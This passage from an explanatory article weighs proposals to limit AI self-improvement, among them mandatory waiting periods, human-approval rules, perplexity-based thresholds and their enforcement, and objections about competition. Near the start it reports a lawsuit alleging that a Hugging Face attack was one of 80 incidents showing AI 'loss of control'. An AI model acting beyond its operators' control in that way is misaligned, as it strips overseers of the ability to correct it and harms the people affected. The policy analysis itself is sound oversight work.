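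States can sue companies under other laws, as California did with OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has yet to test those allegations. If the state wins, other developers may supervise their agents more closely, but a lawsuit comes only after the harm has happened and somebody has discovered it.

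### Proposals for firmer limits

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a much simpler rule in 2024. Their statement, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, rules out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The requirement for assistance matters because a pipeline could run entirely by itself and then wait for a signature, which would give it human approval without human help. Today's pipelines probably comply, since people still choose most projects and approve large runs. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand what they approve, so they would require developers to test that understanding with comprehension audits.

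OpenAI has made a looser promise. Lehane writes that the company shouldn't pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". That leaves OpenAI to judge when it is safe. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals, which suggests OpenAI hasn't yet settled what part people should play.

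Lifland and co-authors (2026) suggest a mandatory waiting period before developers use a new model for AI research, and limits on the computing power used to make models more capable. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the proposal, group it with other attempts to control the pace of research through its inputs.

Suppose a developer produces a new model every six months and must wait three months before using it to help develop later models. The previous model would do the first half of the work on the new model's successor, while staff and outside testers would have three months to find flaws in the new model before it could pass them on. If automation cut the cycle to two months, each model's successor would be finished before the model's waiting period ended, so no model would ever work on its immediate successor. The waiting period would therefore be most restrictive when research was moving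 fastest, and nobody would have to measure a model's capabilities to apply it.

Somebody would still have to define what counts as a new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the second counts as new, a developer that updates its models often might never be allowed to use the latest one. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid the rule by calling every model an update.

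### The case against such rules

Many of the objections concern measurement. The critic of OpenAI's threshold notes that Anthropic has used a threshold of a twofold speed-up rather than a fivefold one. METR estimated that Anthropic's speed-up was roughly twofold but could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, a range too wide to show whether the company had crossed that line. A more exact rule may not help either. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher from an interview study who argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. For example, a rule that a person must approve every training run is easy to check, but a company could obey it while its staff lost track of the research.

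In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models pass a new capability threshold. The company would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores usually meaning a better model. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and that they don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research without passing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

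Enforcement is harder still. A regulator can test a product on the market, but it would need access to a company's records to learn which model wrote last week's training code. OpenAI's proposal does not specify how its limits would be enforced or what role governments might play. The critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold complains that the company also certifies itself. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside evaluator had assessed.

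One objection to strict rules is that they put developers who follow them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it didn't know whether other companies were working to comparable standards. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's framework under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. With Anthropic's change in February, two of the leading developers have reserved the right to relax their rules because of what a rival does. If each expects the other to do so, neither set of rules offers much protection.

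A rule could also hold back safety research. Lehane wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safer, and the agents that Chen and colleagues studied reduced several kinds of bad behaviour. A waiting period that covered all AI research would keep the best models from doing this work. Exempting safety research would solve this, but the exemption would be hard to apply because the same experiment can often serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell.

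The competitive objection is weaker against rules that bind everyone. A developer that has to wait three months loses little to rivals that must wait just as long, which may be why OpenAI, after accepting the drawbacks of its own pause, now asks for mandatory national rules and shared standards. Those rules would have to cover developers in other countries too, and developers could easily break a waiting period in secret.
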